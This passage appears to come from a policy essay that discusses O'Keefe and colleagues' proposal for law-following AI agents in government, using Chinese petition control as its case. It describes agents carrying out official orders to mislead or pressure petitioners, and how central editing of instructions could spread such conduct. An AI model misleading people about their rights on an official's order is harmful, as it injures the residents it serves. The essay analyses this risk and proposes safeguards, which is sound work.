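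Suppose a city orders 50 grid workers to mislead petitioners about their rights. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing the order, and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). If one agent does the work instead, and the single human guardian who approves it has the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, the order succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

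Real workers don't decide independently, and those who fear for their jobs may hardly ever refuse. If each worker had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, all 50 would comply about 61 per cent of the time. Officials can also suppress refusal without replacing anyone, as they did in Xinjiang by ordering police to follow the software without question. This makes the safeguard weaker than the first calculation suggests, but still stronger than a single guardian.

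Refusal can also harm residents. A local official may ignore a central order to accept petitions, whereas an obedient agent would carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to ban AI agents from government. They think agents could improve public services and that governments may eventually need trusted AI to supervise other AI.

Their solution is to build the refusal into the agent. This could work better than relying on frightened employees, since an agent that reliably refused to mislead one petitioner about the law would refuse in every chat group. But people sometimes refuse lawful orders because they find them cruel. A grid worker might decline to visit a grieving petitioner every day, even if the rules required it. An agent limited only by law would message the petitioner every day as ordered. Losing this kind of refusal is a serious drawback where the Party can make a harsh order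 lawful.

Central control of agents also makes it easier to spread a bad decision. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single American judge could change how every law-following agent behaves, and they suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first. In a Chinese city, an official might only need to edit an instruction to change how the city's agents behave. A city could require several people from different offices to approve any change to what its agent says about petitions, and publish the new wording. It could also leave visits to petitioners and decisions to call the police to human staff, and adopt a rule protecting those who refuse an unlawful order.
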